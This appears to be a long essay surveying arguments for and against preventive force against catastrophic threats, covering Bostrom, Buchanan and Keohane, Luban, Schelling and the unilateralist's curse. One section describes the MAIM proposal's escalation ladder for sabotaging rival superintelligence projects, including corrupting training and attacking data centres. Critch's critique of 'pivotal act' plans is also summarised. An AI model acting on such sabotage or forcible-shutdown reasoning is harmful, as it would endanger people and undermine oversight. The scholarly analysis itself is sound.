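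The administration and Bostrom also differ about targets. The administration worried about particular enemies and treated their governments' brutality as part of the evidence. Bostrom worries about what a technology would do once it spread, so a friendly democracy that refused to sign the treaty could be a legitimate target. In both cases, however, the country or coalition that wants to strike also decides whether it has met the conditions. A government could easily combine Bostrom's estimate of the stakes with the National Security Strategy's standard of evidence, and the resulting doctrine would be much more permissive than either.

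### Tiny probabilities

In *Democratising Risk*, the existential-risk researchers Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to how their field combines enormous stakes with small probabilities. The field usually relies on expected value, which multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. They quote a later calculation by Bostrom that assumes a 1% chance that 10^54 people will exist in the future. On that assumption, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than a billion human lives.

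They don't apply this reasoning to a first strike, but if they did, a 1% chance of 10^54 people would count as an expected 10^52 people. A strike that killed a million people would then save as many expected lives as it took if it reduced the risk of extinction by one part in 10^46. No intelligence agency could rule out a danger that small, so by this reasoning almost any rumour about Sudland would justify a strike.

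Cremer and Kemp compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a man who says he is a wizard offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the prize is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

The philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, makes a related objection. Longtermism is the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, and Torres told Farsight, a magazine about the future, that true believers could use it to justify extreme measures, including violence. The Taipei Times (2023) reported an example. Someone asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, how many people could die to stop a superintelligent machine from destroying humanity. He replied that there only needed to be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive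 population", and later deleted the post. One deleted post is weak evidence about a whole movement, but it shows that the reasoning can lead someone to accept deaths on that scale.

 

Replicators would kill everyone alive, so the case for stopping them does not depend on counting 10^54 future people. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a strike that killed a million would have to reduce the risk by at least one part in 8,000 to save at least as many lives, on average, as it took. *A Harmful Idea* traces the trouble with longtermism to the view that losing a living person is morally no different from the failure of a possible person to be born. Someone who rejects that view can still want to stop the replicators.

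Striking also carries a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. Bombing Sudland's laboratory might kill the scientist who would have stopped a later plague, or start a war that ends civilisation. Nobody can say whether these chances are larger or smaller than the chance that the rumour is true, so the calculation gives no reason to strike.

Cremer and Kemp report that people in the field usually answer the objection by saying that the dangers they care about, such as AI, are clearly probable enough. Cremer and Kemp point out that this answer doesn't settle what to do about improbable dangers. They suggest a simple threshold or plausibility test, but acknowledge that some philosophers defend following expected value even in those cases.

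The risk needed to justify a strike would have to be much higher than the risk needed to justify caution. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A calculated risk of four in a million would have given him a good reason to cancel the test, but it would not follow that another country could justifiably have bombed the test site.

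So the objection defeats any principle that multiplies a tiny probability by an astronomically large future. It mostly doesn't apply to the 2002 argument, which concerns a highly probable catastrophe. But anyone who accepts the later calculation will struggle to explain why the probability has to be high.

### Exceptional actions by a few

Cremer and Kemp also ask who would make these decisions. They say that a small, unrepresentative group developed the field's dominant approach, which treats avoiding existential catastrophe as an overwhelming duty, "including through exceptional actions". They single out Bostrom's passage on pre-emptive strikes as an example of the danger of basing authoritative recommendations on speculative thought experiments. They do not accuse him of wanting tyranny, but they write that Stalin used communism to justify a brutal dictatorship even though Marx did not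 intend it for that purpose.

Cremer and Kemp draw their main evidence from emergency powers. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch its weapons. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and in twenty-five minutes seventy million people would be dead. This is probably the closest real example of a standing readiness for drastic action. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the severity and size of the disaster. That is only a correlation, and governments may use such powers where things are already going badly.

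The definition of existential risk makes the problem worse. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the field's first wave to an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview. Bostrom's definition includes not only extinction but also a future in which people survive and technology permanently stops advancing. Read literally, a principle that allows force against existential risks could allow force against countries that tried to halt technology for good. Bostrom does not suggest this, and his example concerns the destruction of the biosphere. Limiting the principle to extinction, or something close to it, would remove the difficulty and lose little.

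Cremer and Kemp doubt that such measures are necessary. They point to weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention banned its hostile use and seems to have curtailed further research. The example is a fair argument against assuming that treaties fail, although governments may have given up little by renouncing weather weapons. It is less relevant to replicators, because a treaty would not be enough if even one country disobeyed it.

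As a remedy, they want deliberative assemblies and ordinary citizens to approve policies for reducing these risks. They think it vanishingly unlikely that citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chance of a techno-utopia. That seems right if the billion include the voters. Democratic approval is less reassuring for a strike on Sudland, because its inhabitants have no vote in Norland, and elected governments have attacked other countries before, as they did in Iraq.

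Like Cremer and Kemp, Bostrom wants a public discussion before any crisis. But he wants the public to accept the case for acting, while they want the public to be able to refuse. A debate about hypothetical robots would not amount to consent to a particular war years later.

How much the objection matters in practice depends on how many powerful people think this way. *Remarks about longtermism* disputes Torres's claim that longtermists have been changing the world with "extraordinary success". It was written by an employee of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded. Cremer and Kemp note that a report by the United Nations Secretary-General mentions existential risks and that Boris Johnson, while British prime minister, referred to the field's work. Neither is evidence that a government would go to war over existential risks.

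### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

The idea has since reached AI policy as deterrence. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, makes the case with a former head of Google and the founder of an AI data company. They argue that a country racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten its rivals. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a country that expected this would have less reason to start. The three writers call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

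The sabotage would escalate in steps. A country would begin by spying on the project, and could then have insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the AI's training. Next it could launch open cyberattacks on the data centres' cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data centres, though the proposal describes bombing as probably unnecessary. The last step would be wider hostilities. To keep the arrangement stable, countries would make these steps clear to one another, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

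Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Even if that is true, a prediction that states will sabotage one another does not show that they are justified in doing so. Their standard is also much looser than Bostrom's. A state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk, and the risk may be only that the state becomes too powerful. This resembles the balance-of-power doctrine that Walzer rejected. The quieter methods of sabotage may also fail to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to provide cover for an attack, but a country that mistakes sabotage for a software fault has not learned that anyone will punish it for trying again.

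*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats MAIM as an alternative to an arms race, but questions how vulnerable large, state-backed projects would be to cyberattacks. If better security and surveillance made sabotage infeasible, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues had already answered part of this objection, saying that burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that insiders and hackers could still reach it.

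*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to a race for artificial general intelligence. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worth its cost only if the value of winning exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the cost of acting. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, the threshold is 1,020 if the strike has an even chance of success, and 9,100 if it has one chance in ten. A strong threat of retaliation therefore makes waiting the better choice. In the AI race, the model assumes that the loser cannot retaliate once the winner has the technology, and that the loser suffers too if the winner loses control of it. Waiting is no longer safe. MAIM would have to supply the missing threat earlier, while the project is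 still under way, so it depends heavily on rivals noticing the project in time.

A threat also deters only if the other side expects to be left alone when it complies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers devices that would make a promise not to strike first believable. One would lock a country's weapons or AI systems against use in a first strike, and another would disable them automatically if the country struck first. But each side would want rules for the lock that it secretly knew how to get around, and a country could build new AI systems without the device, unless its rivals could detect this and the discovery itself disabled the country's existing systems. Narrower limits, such as preventing a system from operating outside a given area, might be easier to agree on and harder to cheat.

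## The view that only accountable institutions may authorise it

Some writers accept that it can be right to act long before an attack is imminent, but think that no state should make this judgement about a threat to itself. They would leave the decision to an institution that also answers to other countries. Under Bostrom's 2002 proposal and the American strategy of the same year, by contrast, whoever wanted to strike would also decide whether the strike was justified.

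### Buchanan and Keohane's scheme

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane designed a procedure of this kind in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). They start from the basic human rights of everyone, including the people of the country under suspicion. Those rights are at risk both from a total ban on preventive force, which could let a massacre go ahead, and from unrestricted permission, which governments could abuse. According to Banta's *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2018), a critical study of such schemes, Buchanan and Keohane would consider preventive force only against someone planning a wrongful act that would cause sudden and massive violations of human rights. This standard would cover Sudland's virus but not the slow growth of its army.

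If Norland wanted to bomb the half-built plant, it would first have to sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would then put its evidence to the Security Council, discuss alternatives to force, and agree to let an impartial body review the affair afterwards. The Council would decide, and any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) could veto the strike.

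After the bombing, the reviewers would compare what Norland had said with what turned out to be true, and judge whether the harm had been proportionate. If they found against Norland, it would owe compensation and, if its troops had occupied Sudland, would lose much of its say in running the country. Buchanan and Keohane foresee that a strong state might promise to pay and then refuse. They suggest that the state hand over assets to a third party before it attacks, an arrangement that the United States and Iran used to settle the hostage crisis in 1981.

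If the reviewers found that Norland had been right, the states that had opposed it would be penalised, and might have to pay for reconstruction or send peacekeeping troops. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to conscientious objection, in which people who refuse to fight may still have to accept comparable burdens and risks, for example as medics.

The review is supposed to influence governments before they use force, because a minister who expects inspectors to check a claim has less reason to exaggerate it. Article 51 of the UN Charter provides a much weaker check. It requires a state that uses force in self-defence to tell the Security Council, but the state reports on itself, and the article specifies no consequences for an unfavourable report.

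If the Council blocked the strike, Norland could take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would hold its own hearing before any strike and its own review afterwards. This second route also makes the penalty for wrongful opposition more credible, because the scheme's review follows a military action, and a veto that prevented the action would apparently leave nothing to review.

The reviewers would also need access to the evidence. Occupying troops could let them in, as in Iraq. After an air raid, though, Sudland would still control the ruins and would have a strong incentive to present them as the remains of a vaccine factory. The review would therefore work best after an invasion, which is the most destructive way to remove a threat.

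### The High-level Panel

The United Nations considered the same question in 2004. Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General, had asked a panel under Anand Panyarachun, a former prime minister of Thailand, to assess the threats to international security. In its report, the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), the panel accepted that a state may strike at an imminent attack without asking anyone, if nothing else would stop the attack and the response is proportionate. A state that fears a more distant attack has to take its evidence to the Security Council, which may authorise force if it chooses. The panel gave the Council five criteria for that decision:

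- Seriousness of threat: the harm is clear and serious enough to justify force at first sight.
- Proper purpose: the main aim is to stop the threat, whatever other motives the states involved may have.
- Last resort: the Council has explored every non-military option, and has reasonable grounds to think that none would succeed.
- Proportional means: the scale, length and intensity of the action are the minimum needed.
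- Balance of consequences: the action has a reasonable chance of success, and its consequences are unlikely to be worse than those of doing nothing.

A government could apply the same criteria itself, so they do not explain why the Council has to decide. The panel argued that many states feel threatened by one another, and that if one may attack on its own judgement, all may. It thought this too dangerous for a world order that rests on states not intervening in each other's affairs.

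The panel's list is more specific than Buchanan and Keohane's test, but nobody has to answer for applying it badly. This matters because Buchanan and Keohane criticise the present system as too permissive as well as too restrictive. One veto can stop a justified war, but if the Council approves an unjustified one, the states that proposed or voted for it face no penalty.

### Why honest governments would still strike too often

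So far, the argument has relied on governments being biased in their own favour, but there would be a problem even if they were not. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group will act more often than it should if any member can act alone, even when all the members want what is best for everyone.

Suppose ten governments have missiles that can reach Sudland's plant. The plant really is making cattle vaccine, so bombing it would be a mistake. Each government studies its own evidence honestly, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it must strike. The chance that any one government gets it right is 95%, but the chance that all ten do is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. That leaves a 40% chance that somebody bombs the plant. With twenty governments, it would be 64%. Bostrom, Sandberg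 and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, give the general formula:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the chance that one actor wrongly decides to act, N is the number of actors, and P is the chance that at least one of them does.

The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. If many people bid for a painting of uncertain value, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and will pay too much. In the same way, the government that bombs Sudland is likely to be the one that has most overestimated the threat.

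Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The governments could share their evidence, although they may still disagree. Each could also allow for the curse by assuming that it is the most alarmed of the ten and that the other nine think a strike is wrong, then estimating how likely the threat is. Few governments would do this well. They could instead keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the government with the tallest president decide, would cut the chance of a mistaken strike from 40% back to 5%.

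Requiring a vote would reduce the risk further. If a strike needed the support of six of the ten governments, the chance of a mistake would be about three in a million. That figure is far too low, because it assumes that the governments make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same lying defector, they are likely to be wrong together, and a vote protects Sudland no better than a single government's decision would. The curse also disappears then, since ten governments that always agree are no more dangerous than one. Real intelligence services share some of their sources, so the true figures would lie somewhere in between.

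Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any member of a group can spoil a project that needs everyone. If the strike on Sudland were justified and each of the five permanent members had an independent 5% chance of wrongly vetoing it, the chance of a wrongful veto would be about 23%. It would be higher if some members were protecting an ally. The argument therefore supports majority decisions much more strongly than the Security Council's current rules.

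*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that actors who know they can be wrong will already be more cautious, so the curse is not a flaw in collective action as such. This is true, but the objection is close to the second remedy and depends on governments being unusually good at doubting themselves. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support telling people to conform. But when a person publishes an unpopular idea, others can still ignore or refute it. A government that bombs a laboratory cannot reverse the deaths, and the curse is worse when an action is irreversible.

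### Deadlock and delay

Deadlock is the objection to leaving the decision to the Security Council that has the most historical support. In a later paper, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane write that the Council's main problem is its failure to act, and their chief example is its failure to stop the genocide in Rwanda. They add that the members most likely to veto a rescue are too powerful to suffer much for it. They still consider the Council legitimate, because the world is better off with it than without it, but they deny that only the Council may ever authorise force.

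Deadlock in the Council has some merit. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who likened the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit because it is safer if the Council cannot act when the great powers are in sharp conflict. If Sudland were China's ally, for example, a Chinese veto would be a warning that bombing the plant could start a much larger war. That is a good reason not to bomb it, though it has no bearing on whether Sudland is making the virus.

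Buchanan and Keohane proposed the coalition of democracies in 2004 as their answer to deadlock, but they became sceptical of it in their later paper on humanitarian intervention. They observe that democratic leaders answer to their own citizens and may give too little weight to the harm they do to foreigners. Russia and China would probably see the coalition as an alliance against them. They might form an alliance of their own or refuse to cooperate on trade or climate change. Chinese participants at meetings in Shanghai and Beijing had criticised the idea vehemently.

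Buchanan and Keohane prefer what they call precommitment regimes. An elected government would sign a contract allowing certain other states to intervene if, for example, its army overthrew it. The Security Council could cancel the contract by nine votes out of fifteen, with no veto. This avoids the dispute over sovereignty, because the country has consented in advance. But it would not help against a government that was building the weapon itself, such as Sudland's, because that government would never sign. It might be more useful against accidents, since a country with dangerous laboratories could agree in advance to let others shut them down if it lost control of them.

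Even if the Council agreed to authorise force, it could do so too late. The panel argued that if an attack is not imminent and the Council refuses to authorise force, there must still be time for negotiation, deterrence and containment, and for a second request later. That follows if imminence depends on how soon the attack will come, but not in the case of the hundred hidden stores, where Norland would have a day to convince fifteen governments. It would also have to show them its evidence, and if any of them told Sudland, the virus would be gone before the vote.

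Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge the trade-off between certainty and timely action. Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then Germany was harder to stop. One solution would be to let a state act without prior authorisation when its last chance is about to pass, then subject it to the same review and penalties. The state would again be judging its own case, but it would risk financial penalties if it judged badly.

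### Holding powerful states to account

Penalties deter only states that expect to pay them. Banta cites critics who doubt that the scheme could bind strong states unless it had something close to the authority of a world government. A permanent member of the Security Council might also veto findings against itself. Buchanan and Keohane would prevent this by having the Council agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural votes, which cannot be vetoed. But a powerful state could refuse to agree to that or to hand over any assets, and attack anyway.

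Buchanan replies, according to Banta, that even powerful states want credibility and allies, and would accept some constraints to get them. Some evidence suggests that approval from the UN Security Council is worth having. The Council approved the Gulf War of 1991, and other countries paid about 80% of its cost. It did not approve the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the United States was paying over 80% of the cost when Buchanan and Keohane were writing. The comparison is imperfect because Iraq had invaded Kuwait before the first war, which gave other countries more reason to contribute. The United States also went ahead in 2003 despite the prospect of paying most of the cost.

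Steven Lee raises a different objection, which better enforcement would not answer. In *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), he argues that defenders of preventive force must show how a state can be liable to attack when its aggression is only expected, and that Buchanan and Keohane do not. He is surely right that an institution's vote cannot change what Sudland's conscripts have done. Buchanan replies that preventive force can defend against people who are wrongfully imposing a terrible risk on others. This applies to the officials who ordered the virus, but it does not settle McMahan's doubts about the conscripts. An institution could still help to test a lesser-evil justification, because a sceptical audience is more likely to notice if the expected good is too small to justify the harm.

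Banta himself objects that the scheme neglects what happens after the fighting. He imagines a version of the 2003 Iraq war that would have satisfied the scheme's designers. In this version, Iraq really has the alleged weapons and ties to terrorists, much of the world accepts the American-led coalition as legitimate, and the United States has agreed to an impartial review. He then asks whether the aftermath would have been any better, given that the real war led to an estimated half a million Iraqi deaths, most of them after the invasion.

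He thinks it would not. By one rule of thumb, an occupier needs about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, which for Iraq meant over 500,000. The United States never had even 200,000 there. If it had announced a force of half a million in advance, Iraqis would probably have seen the invasion as a war of conquest. With fewer troops, the looting would have followed much as it did. The scheme would not have prevented the decision to disband the Iraqi army, which put some 400,000 soldiers out of work.

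Like Lee's argument about proportionality, this one is more persuasive about invasions than about a raid on one plant. Banta also assumes that the review would have gone well for the United States. If the reviewers had counted the years of occupation, they might have found the war disproportionate, and a government that expected such a verdict would have had some reason not to invade. But the prospect of that verdict deters an invasion only if someone can foresee the chaos, and Banta's point is largely that nobody reliably can.

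### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom returned to the problem of delay in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he considers institutions that would have to exist before the danger did. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as 15% of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

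His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Deterrence would fail because some of the world's billions of people would want to use the bomb whatever happened to them. States would need what he calls preventive policing, the ability to stop almost anyone who began to prepare an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck. Software would monitor the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

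Bostrom also mentions the cruder alternative of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

Policing within countries would not be enough if one country refused to do it, or if governments themselves had reason to use the weapon. Bostrom therefore adds global governance, meaning the ability to make every state comply when the stakes are this high. He compares a country that rejected the surveillance to protect privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. But his argument does not require whoever holds this power to be accountable. He says a single dominant superpower would satisfy the hypothesis if it could impose a solution on all other states in an emergency, a position Buchanan and Keohane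 would be unlikely to accept.

He wants people to think about this early because cooperation is slow. The nuclear powers have known for decades that they could destroy one another, but have only partly disarmed. A new danger might leave only days or hours to respond, and no one can build a worldwide surveillance system in that time. One option is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off.

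Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who knew they were always being recorded might become timid and conventional. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The next government could switch on even a system kept on standby, although he suggests designing it so that several independent bodies would have to consent before anyone could use it. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks, and he regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question.

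The philosopher Michael Huemer reaches a similar conclusion in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), though he writes that he had seen no very strong argument against libertarianism until he thought about technology. As technology advances, it lets people do more with less money and skill, and nearly all of it can be used for harm as well as good. If that continues, one person will eventually be able to kill everyone, and among eight billion people somebody will want to. Huemer doubts that governments could restrict every such technology, since they may not see the next one coming, and he thinks defence usually costs more than attack. The only option he sees left is to watch everyone all the time, especially officials. He does not welcome this, and asks his readers for a better idea.

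One of them replied that states have historically been the best means for a small group to destroy whole peoples, so a stronger state is itself an existential risk. Huemer agreed, but said that this did not address the danger from individuals. Whether a stronger state is worth the risk depends on how likely a black ball is, which nobody knows, and on whether anyone could oversee the people doing the watching. The fear of tyranny is a much weaker objection to Buchanan and Keohane's reviewers, who would investigate a government only after it had asked to attack another country.

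## The argument that readiness to act spreads to unwarranted cases

Votes and reviews can stop some bad decisions to strike first, but other writers worry about an earlier moment, when a state announces that it may strike first or builds the means to do so. They expect this readiness to spread to cases that do not warrant it, even if the original case was sound. Other states may claim the same permission, or attack because they fear its use. Governments may misjudge a threat or stretch a vague rule to suit themselves. The institution that holds the power may look for reasons to use it, and somebody may turn the weapons to a different purpose. These possibilities depend on different assumptions, so a safeguard against one may not prevent another.

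### Judging the rule by its effects

In *Preventive War*, David Luban (2004) gives a detailed version of the argument against a general permission. He reduces the case for preventive war to the claims that it protects the security of one's own state, which is worth protecting, and that fighting now is better than fighting later. He grants that both are sometimes true, but asks what would happen if states generally accepted them as sufficient grounds for war. This is a form of rule consequentialism, which judges a rule by the results of people generally following it.

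States often ignore the rules of war, so Luban asks how well a rule would work if most states followed it most of the time because they believed in it, rather than how well it works now. He avoids asking what would happen if every state always obeyed, because the best rule might then be pacifism.

Luban tests a rule that lets a state go to war over an emerging threat, and even conquer the other country, whenever striking early is more advantageous than waiting until the enemy's attack is imminent. He expects this rule to cause far too many wars because it would permit many more of them, rest the decision on judgements that people make badly, and turn rivals into legitimate targets for one another. Governments could also lie about the threat, but Luban puts less weight on that because he wants an argument that also applies to honest governments.

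A defender of the rule could ask how many wars are too many, since a small war now may prevent a larger one if the enemy is going to attack anyway. Walzer thought nobody could do this calculation, because it would take experiments in which states fought some wars and refrained from others. Luban replies that we can get a rough answer from history. States have mostly gone to war whenever they thought it in their interest, much as they would under the broad rule. In the twentieth century, those that treated aggressive war as ordinary policy killed tens of millions of people. This is strong evidence against letting states conquer their neighbours, but weaker evidence against a rule that permits only wars honestly meant as prevention, since most of those states were not trying to prevent anything.

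### Precedent

A state that claims a right to strike first can hardly deny it to others. Luban recounts that in August 2002 Henry Kissinger, the former American Secretary of State, warned against making prevention a principle available to every nation, and noted that it would give India and Pakistan the right to attack each other. Luban says the same of North Korea and Japan, Ethiopia and Eritrea, and Israel and Syria. He adds that during the Cold War the rule could have justified a first strike by either superpower that saw a good opportunity.

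He concedes in a footnote that many of these wars would still be unjustified because they would be disproportionate or unnecessary. The precedent would do little harm if other states copied all of Norland's conditions along with its conclusion, but the worry is that they would copy only the conclusion. Suppose Norland bombs Sudland's plant after years of failed negotiation, and a third country, Eastmark, then bombs its neighbour's fertiliser factory and cites Norland's raid. Norland's diplomats could explain the difference, but they would seem to be defending a privilege.

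The argument also assumes that precedents affect what governments do. A ruler who has decided on conquest can find some other excuse, so a precedent matters mainly to a hesitant government or to allies who might have objected. One reason it could matter to a hesitant government, according to Luban, is that when lives are at stake, there is little difference between what a government may do and what it would be prudent to do. A minister who was free to strike, chose not to, and then lost a city would find that choice very hard to explain.

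One way to stop the permission from spreading would be to reserve it for a single country. Luban considers whether the United States, as a kind of sheriff, might have a wider right of prevention than other countries. He does not rule out this double standard in principle, but he has not found a good enough argument for it.

### Mutual fear

Readiness to strike first can also provoke an attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same thing.

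Schelling turned this into a model of two countries. Say that Norland and Sudland each value peace at 1, a successful surprise attack on the other at 0.7, a war in which both strike at once at 0, and suffering a surprise attack at −0.7. Neither is aggressive, since both prefer peace even to a successful surprise. If P is the chance that the other country will strike, the expected values are:

Waiting: (1 − P) × 1 + P × (−0.7)

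Striking: (1 − P) × 0.7 + P × 0

When P is 20%, waiting is worth 0.66 and striking 0.56, so it is better to wait. When P is 40%, waiting is worth 0.32 and striking 0.42. The two are equal at 30%, so each country strikes if it thinks the other is more than 30% likely to strike. In Schelling's general formula, the threshold is 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack.

Suppose Norland and Sudland each believe at first that there is a 20% chance the other will attack, perhaps because of a rash general, and so both wait. Norland then announces that it will strike first against emerging dangers, and Sudland raises its estimate to 35%. Sudland now does better by striking than by waiting. Norland can work this out, so it expects an attack and has a reason to strike as well, although it has learned nothing new about Sudland's generals.

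New weapons can have this effect even if neither country's intentions change. If Norland buys faster missiles, a successful surprise attack might become worth 0.9 to Norland, and Sudland might lose 0.9 if it is surprised. Norland's threshold then falls to 12.5% and Sudland's to 25%. The 20% chance that both countries had tolerated is now above Norland's threshold, so Norland strikes. Schelling concludes that a country can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to achieve surprise, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compares this to two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

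Schelling also found that fear reinforces itself less easily than the story of the burglar suggests. If both countries are rational and both know that the basic risk is 20%, each can see that the other has no reason to strike out of fear, so suspicion doesn't grow. Both strike if the basic risk puts either country over its threshold, and otherwise both wait.

A gradual spiral needs something else, such as nervousness. Suppose each country has a 10% chance of attacking for its own reasons, and fear adds half the chance it sees of the other attacking. The figure rises to 15%, then 17.5%, and settles at 20%. If fear added nine-tenths, the figure would climb towards certainty. Schelling shows that a voting body whose members have different thresholds can produce a similar effect, and so can an imperfect warning system. A commander who is more afraid of missing a real attack will react to weaker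 signals, so he is more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and launch his own planes. That gives the other side more to fear. Schelling's result about perfectly informed players is therefore not very reassuring about real governments, which have nervous ministers, cabinets whose members disagree, and imperfect radar.

Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, applies this reasoning to the American strategy of 2002. Where states generally observe a rule against using force first, each is usually safer waiting, and because the same is true of its rival, waiting becomes safer still. Shue acknowledges that a state may still attack out of hatred, or because it has a strong first strike and a weak defence. But the rule removes one common motive for war, the reasonable fear of being attacked while waiting. A government that publishes a plan to strike first restores that motive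 for its rivals.

The same could happen between companies. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, criticises people who think the best or only way to reduce existential risk is for one team with a safe artificial general intelligence to forcibly shut down every other project to build one. He thinks their arguments are flawed and that the view harms the institutions that adopt it. A laboratory that believed a competitor meant to shut it down, for example, would have a reason to work faster and share less, or to ask its government for protection, even if the competitor never acted. The sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many people and institutions should bring about the change through many separate acts. Critch accepts that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more practical and carry less extreme risks.

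Bostrom noticed a related difficulty with his own proposal. In a footnote to his 2002 argument for readiness, he writes that preparing for nanotechnology becomes more complicated when one considers the "memetic consequences" of advocating various positions at various times, meaning how ideas spread and influence people. He does not say which consequences he means. But he wants the public to accept the case for acting before a danger appears, and foreign governments could hear that case too and be alarmed. A secret plan would avoid alarming them until it leaked, but it could not win the public support he thinks democracies need.

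### Misjudgement and self-serving use

A government can misapply the rule even when it has no rival to frighten. Luban gives two reasons. Reasonable people disagree about complicated questions, a fact the philosopher John Rawls called the "burdens of judgment", and people seldom think rationally about important decisions under high risk. A threat several years away raises both problems, since even the leaders of the threatening state may not know what they will want by then. States also differ in how much risk they will tolerate, and the general permission does not specify how much is too much.

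Warning signs can mislead even when a threat looks close. Shue gives the example of Kissinger raising the alert level of American nuclear forces in October 1973 to warn the Soviet Union to stay out of a conflict. The Soviet government could have mistaken the signal for preparations to attack. If it is this hard to tell a signal from an imminent attack, a government will make many more mistakes about threats that are years away.

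Putting a number in the rule would not necessarily help. Luban considers a rule that treats an attack as imminent if its probability is above 80%. Suppose there is a 10% chance every year that Sudland will attack Norland. The chance of at least one attack in N years is 1 − 0.9^N, which passes 80% after a little more than 15 years. Norland could call the attack imminent today, even though a 10% chance in any given year suggests that Sudland probably does not intend to attack at all. Luban concludes that one also has to look at the enemy's record, policies and intentions. In his view, proof that Saddam Hussein was seeking nuclear weapons to give to terrorists would have been a reason for war, but the chance that some successor might do so one day would not.

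Governments can also stretch a rule deliberately. After the invasion of Iraq, the American official John Bolton said that the real issue was the capability Iraq had sought, not whether Saddam Hussein had possessed banned weapons, and he pointed out that Saddam had kept a group of scientists. Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ scientists who could build nuclear weapons. He thinks Bolton was trying to cover up a mistake, but he considers such remarks dangerous because they leave other countries unsure what might provoke an invasion.

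The review that Buchanan and Keohane propose would deal better with deliberate stretching of the justification for pre-emption than with honest error, because a minister who sincerely believes the intelligence reports has nothing to hide from inspectors.

### Luban's narrower permission

Luban thinks some preventive wars can be justified. Supporters of prevention often point out that Britain and France might have avoided the Second World War by attacking Hitler before he had finished rearming. Luban dislikes the use of "appeasement" as an insult, and warns that if states attacked every rival that armed, strong states would endlessly suppress weaker ones. But he thinks the example supports a limited exception. Hitler had glorified violence since the start of his career and had acted on his beliefs, so his rearmament meant something different from an ordinary country's.

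Luban would therefore allow preventive war against what he calls rogue states. Such a state is militaristic, has an ideology that approves of violence and a record of acting on it, and is building up the means to threaten others. An attack by a state like this may be years away but is very likely, and he argues that imminence should be a matter of likelihood rather than time. He adds several limits to keep the exception small:

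- Only the likely victim may strike. Even if Iraq had been building nuclear weapons, Luban thinks it would probably have used them against Iran or Israel, so the United States and Britain would have had no right to invade.
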